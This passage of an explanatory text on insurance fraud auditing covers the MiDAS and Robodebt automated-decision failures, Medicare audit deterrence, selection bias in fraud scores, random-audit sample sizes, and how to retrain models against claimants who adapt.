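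The system next sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why she was under suspicion. If she did not answer within ten days, the system defaulted to a finding of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit's decision in a later appeal in the same case, also describes how an unreturned questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

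The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The table gives the results reported in its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

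That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. A higher error rate of 93% also circulates. According to the complaint, it comes from the state auditor's findings on 22,427 of the computer's decisions.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could detect a mismatch between two records, but a mismatch is weak evidence of intent. An insurer's system should therefore decide separately whether a figure is wrong, whether to refuse payment and whether to allege fraud, especially where fraud forfeits the whole claim.

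The agency reversed 44% of the cases that had gone to an investigator, about half the rate for cases that had not. The investigators may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, or those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Either way, 44% is far too high, so adding a person to the process is not enough. The complaint alleges that staff who oversaw the system after August 2015 used no more discretion than the software had.

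The low number of appeals could also have misled a manager into thinking the other findings were sound. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, were resolved on appeal. But according to the complaint, many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appealing had passed.

According to the complaint, the agency's contingency fund also grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. Letting an insurer keep the fines makes its promise to audit more credible, as an earlier section showed, but it also rewards false accusations. If the insurer in the running example kept its fines, it would gain 2,000 from every wrongful finding.

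The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million class action settlement three months after the state's supreme court ruled that the claimants could seek damages under the state constitution. A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By then, many of those accused had lost homes or gone bankrupt, and refunds do not reverse that harm.

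### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale, although it demanded repayment of debts without formally finding fraud. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains how "Robodebt" worked between July 2015 and November 2019. The government spread the income in people's tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits.

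Suppose a woman earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives 500 a fortnight. She would therefore appear to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported none.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. It puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of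 the cancelled debts and the two settlements. It also reports that some people affected went hungry or died by suicide.

### Why a model's mistakes fall on similar people

Averaging income works well for people with steady jobs and badly for people with irregular work, so its mistakes were concentrated in one group. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had some staff involvement. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of them, or nearly 5,000. (The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the people may still have been overpaid.)

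Michigan's and Australia's systems used simple fixed rules, but a learned model can produce the same pattern because it also treats similar cases alike. In the running example, an error rate of 1% could mean that every honest claimant runs a 1% risk whenever the insurer audits her. It could also mean that one claimant in a hundred bought her bicycle for cash at a market, and the model always treats a missing shop record as proof of a lie. That claimant has a 50% chance of losing 2,000 each time she claims, so a true claim for 1,000 is worth nothing to her on average, and the policy deters her as much as it deters an opportunist.

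A human adjuster might make the same mistake, but other adjusters might not. If one adjuster in fifty distrusted cash purchases, this claimant would have only a 2% chance of getting that adjuster. With a model, the claimant will have the same problem every time she claims, and perhaps at every insurer that uses the model. A second opinion from that model won't help her. The second review needs different evidence, or at least a person who hasn't adopted the model's reasoning.

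One advantage of shared mistakes is that an insurer can correct them together. If it records which evidence led to each finding, it can reopen every affected case as soon as it discovers that the evidence was unreliable. It should do so without waiting for claimants to appeal, because few people in Michigan did.

### What to do when a claimant doesn't reply

MiDAS treated claimants who didn't reply as guilty, which is unfair to people who never saw the question. But an insurer can't just close the file when a claimant stops replying, for the same reason that it can't let a claimant withdraw without risk after it selects their claim for audit.

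The insurer should withhold payment and carry on with the audit using other sources, such as the shop or the police. It should find that the claimant lied only if those sources prove it. This is fairer but weakens deterrence, because some liars who go silent will escape the fine. If the insurer can prove a lie in a share q of such cases, and a silent liar otherwise just goes unpaid, the audit probability in the running example must be at least

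1 / (1 + q)

When q is a half, this is 67% instead of 50%, so the insurer needs about 17 more audits a year, costing about 1,700. That seems a reasonable price for not fining people who missed a letter. An honest claimant who turns up later should still be able to provide her evidence and get paid.

### Legal limits and the duty to explain

After the MiDAS failures, Michigan passed legislation that prohibits findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies found by a computer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The U.S. Department of Labor also disallowed using quarterly averages to establish that someone had worked in a particular week. These rules concern unemployment benefits, but they would be good practice for private insurers too.

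More general laws also restrict automated decisions. Legislators keep amending these laws, so an insurer should have a lawyer check the following outline against the current texts.

- **European Union:** The General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes an exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists decisions about public benefits as high-risk. For insurance, its list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, but not the settlement of claims.
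- **United Kingdom:** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions that Britain had inherited from the EU, while keeping safeguards such as the right to contest a decision. The financial regulator's rules also require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly.
- **United States:** Rules on claims vary by state. A model law written by the association of state insurance regulators treats failing to give a prompt and reasonable explanation for a denial as an unfair practice.

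A duty to explain refusals can conflict with keeping an audit rule secret, but the conflict is limited because a refused claimant mainly needs to know what evidence counted against her. If an audit finds that the shop has no record of selling her the bicycle, the insurer can tell her so without revealing why it audited her, and she can reply that she bought it at a market. If the insurer refuses her because of a fraud score alone, it can't explain the refusal without discussing the score. This is another reason to use scores only for choosing whom to audit.

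The insurer can also safely tell a claimant why it chose her claim for audit if it chose at random, at a published rate. Warning signs that the insurer has good reason to keep secret, such as a link to an earlier suspicious claim, are more difficult, because an honest claimant can't correct a false link that she doesn't know about.

One compromise is to show such rules only to independent experts. The royal commission on Robodebt, a public inquiry, recommended letting independent experts scrutinize business rules and algorithms, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The EU's Court of Justice took a related approach in a 2025 credit-scoring case, holding that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that if it claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

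The value of secrecy is also limited. In the running example, a fraud score based on warning signs that nobody can avoid cuts the annual cost of audits from 5,000 to 400. If the insurer had to disclose every sign and liars learned to avoid them all, it could go back to auditing half of its claims at random. Full disclosure would therefore cost it at most 4,600 a year, or less than 5 per policy.

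## Checking whether the audits work

Whether or not the insurer discloses its warning signs, it needs to check whether its audits still deter people. Managers usually look at the hit rate and the payments that audits have stopped. The table gives both for four versions of the running example.

| Policy | Audits | Hit rate | Payments that audits stop | False claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of half of claims, everyone deterred | 50 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
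| Audits of half of honest claims, by a rule every opportunist knows | 50 | 0% | 0 | 45,000 |
| No commitment | 56 | 10% | 5,556 | 5,556 |
| Audits of flagged claims only, score flags 30% of false claims | 17.5 | 77% | 13,500 | 31,500 |

The best and worst policies in the table have the same hit rate, and the policy with the most impressive figures lets through 31,500 in false claims.

The payments that audits stop understate what audits save, because they leave out the false claims that audits deter people from filing. In the top row, audits save the insurer 45,000 compared with never auditing, but none of this appears in its records. Recoveries are also a poor guide to how much fraud remains. The US government recovers more than $5 billion a year from healthcare fraud enforcement, which *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) describes as probably a small portion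 of an unknown total.

### What Medicare's audits deterred

A researcher needs a comparison group to count claims that nobody filed. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found one in Medicare, the American government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people. In 2011 Medicare directed private auditing firms to start reclaiming payments for unnecessary hospital stays. Four firms each covered one region, and some audited far more than others. Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a regional border, before and after the change. These hospitals had followed similar trends until 2011, so the auditors probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

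When the share of admissions audited rose by one percentage point, admissions fell by about 2%. They stayed lower even after Medicare cut back the audits. The table shows what that extra percentage point was worth per hospital by 2015. Medicare later offered to return part of the money it had reclaimed if hospitals dropped their appeals, so Shi made two calculations.

| | Medicare returns 68% of reclaimed money | Medicare keeps it all |
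|---|---|---|
| Fees to auditors | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money reclaimed and kept | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

When officials judged whether the programme was worth its cost, they counted only the recoveries, which came to between $2.60 and $8.20 for each dollar of fees. This left out most of the benefit. In 2011, 57% of the manual reviews found nothing wrong, which might also have persuaded a manager to do fewer of them.

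Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that the audits saved Medicare. Most of this spending came in a single burst in 2011, which suggests that it went on software, training and consultants rather than on answering auditors' letters every year.

A fall in claims is good only if the missing claims were unjustified. Shi checked this using a 2013 rule that protected a stay from these audits if the patient's time in hospital spanned two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to qualify, so their admissions were more likely to be audited. Florida hospitals admitted fewer of these patients, up to 25% fewer among those of middling severity, but the patients were no more likely to return to hospital within 30 days. This is reassuring, although return visits would not reveal every kind of harm.

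An insurer should not expect $24 for every dollar it spends on audits. Medicare's audits mostly deterred unnecessary care rather than invented claims, and hospitals file thousands of claims, so they learn about audits much faster than a policyholder does. Medicare's auditors also imposed no fine. A hospital that had to return a payment still lost the money it had spent treating the patient, but someone who invents a burglary has spent almost nothing and so would lose little by returning the payment. Estimates from other settings vary widely. Shi cites a study of whistleblower lawsuits that found $7 of deterred spending for each dollar of settlements, and a study of tax audits that found 42 cents for each dollar of adjustments.

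A large insurer could measure how its audit rate affects claims by giving randomly chosen policyholders a higher rate and telling them so. Suppose it announces a rate of 50% to 50,000 policyholders and 60% to another 50,000. If each policyholder has a 10% chance of a true loss, each group will file about 5,000 true claims, and a gap of more than about 190 claims would be hard to attribute to chance. If the 60% group files clearly fewer claims, the higher rate is either deterring liars whom the lower rate didn't deter or putting off honest people. To tell which, the insurer could check whether customers with losses confirmed by an outside record, such as those on a street that lost power, also claim less often in the 60% group.

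### The frauds a score never sees

Insurers usually train fraud scores on previously audited claims, because those are the only claims whose truth they know. If an insurer never audits food-spoilage claims below 100, its data will contain no proven lies of that kind. The score will then rate such claims as safe, so the insurer will keep paying them unchecked.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied this loop in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. Insurers commonly rank claims by predicted fraud and always investigate those at the top. In simulations, a model that kept learning from such audits could fail to find the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it was given. A model appeared to learn correctly when the insurer instead chose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. That rule is designed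 for learning and is not enough for deterrence. A claim with a 1% score would be audited only a fiftieth as often as one with a 50% score, so the audits would do little to deter liars who can keep their scores low.

The data have another gap if the insurer refuses high-scoring claims without an audit. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that when a system classifies something as fraud and acts on it, nobody learns whether the classification was right. In the paper's setting, the cases that the system lets through eventually turn out to be fraudulent or honest. But a false insurance claim may never come to light once the insurer has paid it, so an insurer that relied on a score alone would learn from neither its payments nor its refusals.

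Letting adjusters choose which claims to audit introduces a different error. Suppose 100 claimants change their stories. An adjuster audits the 20 who sounded nervous on the telephone and finds that 10 of them lied. Of the 80 who weren't audited, 4 also lied. Nobody recorded who sounded nervous, so a model trained on the audits estimates that half of claimants who change their stories are lying, when the true figure is 14%.

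Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, corrected this overestimate without random audits. They jointly estimated one equation for whether the adjuster audits a claim and another for whether the claim is false. The results came close to those from a random auditing strategy but varied somewhat with which features of a claim went into the equations.

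This method is useful for an insurer with years of adjusters' files, but much less useful once software applies a fixed rule, because the rule may leave whole categories of claims unaudited. Random audits measure fraud in those categories directly and can also show whether a statistical correction has worked.

The US Internal Revenue Service keeps measurement separate from enforcement. According to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, it audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It trains its risk score on these random audits and excludes targeted ones.

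Henderson and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found plenty of unpaid tax but gave badly biased estimates of the total. A small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias. To guarantee an unbiased estimate, they gave every return some known chance of selection and weighted each result by one divided by that chance.

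An insurer can use the same weights to estimate how many claims are false. Suppose it audits 60% of flagged claims and finds 30 lies, and audits 5% of unflagged claims and finds 4. It should estimate that there are 50 false claims among the flagged (30/0.6) and 80 among the unflagged (4/0.05), even though it found fewer lies in the unflagged group.

The same mistake occurs when people check an AI system's labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes that people commonly check only the records the system flagged. In one of its examples, the records the system missed accounted for 91% of the bias in the final result. The paper recommends a pilot audit of both flagged and unflagged records to decide where to focus further checks. But a pilot can be too small to settle this. One pilot of 400 records found only four misses and was inconclusive.

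### How many random audits it takes

The estimate of 80 false claims above rests on only four findings, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 20 to 200. To estimate a false share of about m to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an insurer needs roughly

1.96² × m(1 − m) / e²

random audits. If about 2% of unflagged claims are false and the insurer wants to be within one percentage point, this comes to 753 audits, or 75,300 at 100 each. They would find about 15 false claims. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many audits.

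This is impractical for the insurer in the running example, which would need nearly eight years to receive 753 unflagged claims from honest people. It would have to pool its results with other insurers or accept a much rougher answer. Even a large insurer learns little from a few clean audits. If it checks 50 unflagged claims at random and finds no lies, as many as 6% of its unflagged claims could still be false.

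An insurer that already audits unflagged claims at random to deter liars can make this measurement at no extra cost. With 10,000 unflagged claims a year and a random audit rate of 28.6%, as in the earlier example of a weak score, it would have 2,860 results, enough to estimate a share of 2% to within about half a percentage point. The insurer's log of draws should also show which claims had a flag, so that it can separate these results from the other audits.

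Audits that make mistakes distort the estimate. If they catch a share d of lies and wrongly condemn a share α of honest claimants, the share of audits that find a lie will be

dm + α(1 − m)

If d is 80% and α is 1%, investigators will flag about 2.6% of the claims they audit when 2% are fraudulent, and 1% when none are. When fraud is rare, much of the fraud the insurer measures may therefore be its own errors. The insurer can estimate d and α by giving investigators some test files for which it already knows the right answer, without telling them which files are tests.

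### Signs that claimants have learned the rule

A cluster of claims just below a limit is the easiest sign to look for. Suppose the insurer audits claims above 500 and normally receives about as many between 450 and 500 as between 500 and 550. If it now receives 75 in the lower band and 40 in the upper, the gap of 35 is more than three times what chance would typically produce. Shops price many things at 499, so the insurer should also compare these counts with those from before it introduced the limit. Moving the limit is a better test, because a cluster that moves with it is unlikely to come from shop prices.

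Shi ran a test like this on the midnight rule. Hospitals could have protected stays by recording patients who arrived after midnight as having come before it, but recorded arrivals did not bunch just before midnight. Hospitals record the time as soon as a patient walks in, which makes it hard to change. Claimants can change the amount of a claim much more easily, so an insurer should expect more bunching than Shi found.

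A flag may also become less common after the insurer releases a new model. This can mean that liars have learned to avoid it or that they have stopped lying. The table shows how similar the two cases look for an insurer with 950 honest claims and 50 false ones. It uses the flags from the running example, which appear on 4% of honest claims and, at first, on half of false ones.

| | Share of claims with a flag | False share of unflagged claims |
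|---|---|---|
| At release | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Later, if liars stop filing | 4.0% | 0% |
| Later, if liars avoid every flag | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The last two rows have almost the same share of flagged claims, and only random audits of unflagged claims can distinguish them.

Similar wording across claims from unrelated people could mean that the claimants are copying a script that works. Similarity is weaker evidence of this than it used to be, because honest claimants who ask the same AI assistant for help will also sound alike. The insurer should audit a random sample from each new group of similar claims and compare the share that are false with the share among other claims. It shouldn't count the fact that a claim belongs to the group as evidence against the claimant.

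The most direct sign is that random audits find more fraud than the score predicts. If the score implies that 1% of unflagged claims are false, 753 random audits should find seven or eight. Chance would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so a count that high means the score probably underestimates fraud. Claimants may have learned the rule, or the score may have been wrong from the start. Learning is more likely if the excess was absent in the first months after release and then grew.

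### Retraining against claimants who adapt

The usual response to these signs is to retrain the model on recent data, but that data reflects what liars did under the old model, and they may do something else under the new one. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the same problem soon returns and the model needs retraining again.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change what they predict. They show that, under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to each change. Otherwise, it may never settle. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining makes the model alternate between predicting 1 and 0, and it is completely wrong every time. Always predicting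 one half would halve the error.

A claims handler could fall into the same cycle. If last month's lies were about bicycles, the new model audits bicycle claims, liars switch to phones, and next month's model audits phone claims. Auditing both kinds of claim at random would be better than auditing only one.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a formula for a simple version of this process. Applied to phone claims, suppose that when the model predicts a false share of h, the actual share becomes

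s + βh

Here s is the share of claims that would be false if the model predicted no fraud, and β measures how strongly claimants react to the prediction. β is negative because predicted fraud brings audits, which drive liars elsewhere. The designer can also add a penalty δ that makes each new model predict the observed share divided by 1 + δ. With repeated retraining, the predictions then settle only if |β| is smaller than 1 + δ. The table shows the predictions when s is 12% and the original model predicted no fraud.

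| Retraining | β = −0.5, no penalty | β = −1, no penalty | β = −1, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Second | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Third | 9% | 12% | 6.2% |
| Fourth | 7.5% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Settles at | 8% | Never | 4.8% |

The penalty stops the endless swings but makes the model less accurate. When it predicts that 4.8% of claims are false, 7.2% actually are. Hardt shows how to correct for this and how to estimate β from three successive models, by dividing the latest change in the prediction by the change before it and multiplying by 1 + δ. In the middle column, the prediction falls by 12 points and then rises by 12, which gives a β of −1. This works only while claimants keep reacting in the same way, because a change in their behaviour for some other reason would distort the estimate.

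The opportunists in the running example react more abruptly than this formula allows, since a tiny change in the model can push the audit probability past 50% and change what all of them do. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once people's response passes a certain strength, finding a model that retraining would leave unchanged is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which is unlikely to have an efficient method. They also warn that a large penalty may remove the stable models worth finding. This is a worst-case result, and a particular insurer's problem may be easier, but a designer shouldn't assume that enough rounds of retraining will find a good policy.

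*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that updates more slowly in effect moves first. Spammers tailor their messages to a spam filter that stays the same for months, but if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how it will react.

Both sides can do better when the model is faster than the people. In one of the paper's examples, people can shift their data by up to twice its natural spread. They shift it as far as they can when the model is slow, but only half as far when it is fast, because a bigger shift would lead the fast model to give their data less weight. By the paper's formulas, switching from the slow model to the fast one lowers the model's avoidable error from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises people's gain from 0.40 to 0.50.

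Insurers should be cautious about relying on this. It requires claimants to hold back for the sake of their future results, as a company that files claims for thousands of customers might. A person who plans to make one false burglary claim has no reason to hold back. Insurers may also be unable to move faster than claimants, however often they retrain, because they learn about a new trick only from completed audits, while filing software could copy it to all its users in an afternoon. If the trick makes 5% of unflagged claims false, an insurer that audits 27 of them at random each year will wait about nine months on average for its first example. One that audits 2,860 will wait two or three days, plus the time an audit takes.

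A small insurer should therefore assume that it moves first. It can retrain its model to reduce the number of audits, but each new model should still pass the earlier test by deterring liars who know every audit probability.

### A review schedule

The table sets out a reasonable schedule for an insurer with several thousand claims a year. A smaller insurer would have to wait longer for enough data.

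| When | What to check | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Completed audits against the log of draws | A payment on a selected claim with no audit result | Block such payments and find the cause |
| Every month | Claims just below and just above each limit | A gap three times what chance would typically produce | Audit claims below the limit at the deterrence probability |
| Every month | Share of claims with each flag, and groups with similar wording | A sharp fall in a flag, or a new group | Audit a random sample of unflagged claims, or of the group |
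| Every quarter | False claims found by random audits of unflagged claims | More than chance would produce 1% of the time if the score were right | Raise the random audit rate, then retrain |
| Before each release | Claims from a program that has learned from past audits | Any kind of false claim below the deterrence probability | Raise the audit rate for that kind before release |
| Every year | Investigators' results on test files | More mistakes than the audit rate allows for | Reopen affected cases and recalculate the rate |
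| Every year | Number of claims in groups with different audit rates | Clearly fewer claims in the group with the higher rate | Adopt the higher rate, unless honest people have stopped claiming |

Triggers need to be strict because the insurer checks often. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. With a 1% rate, that happens in about one year in nine.

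When random audits find too much fraud, the insurer should raise their rate before retraining the score, because this works even if nobody yet knows what the liars are doing. In the running example, raising the rate for unflagged claims from 28.6% to 50% would add about 21 audits a year and cost about 2,100, which is less than the insurer would lose to three or four opportunists who had learned to avoid the flags. The insurer can lower the rate again once a retrained score flags enough of the most skilful liars' claims.
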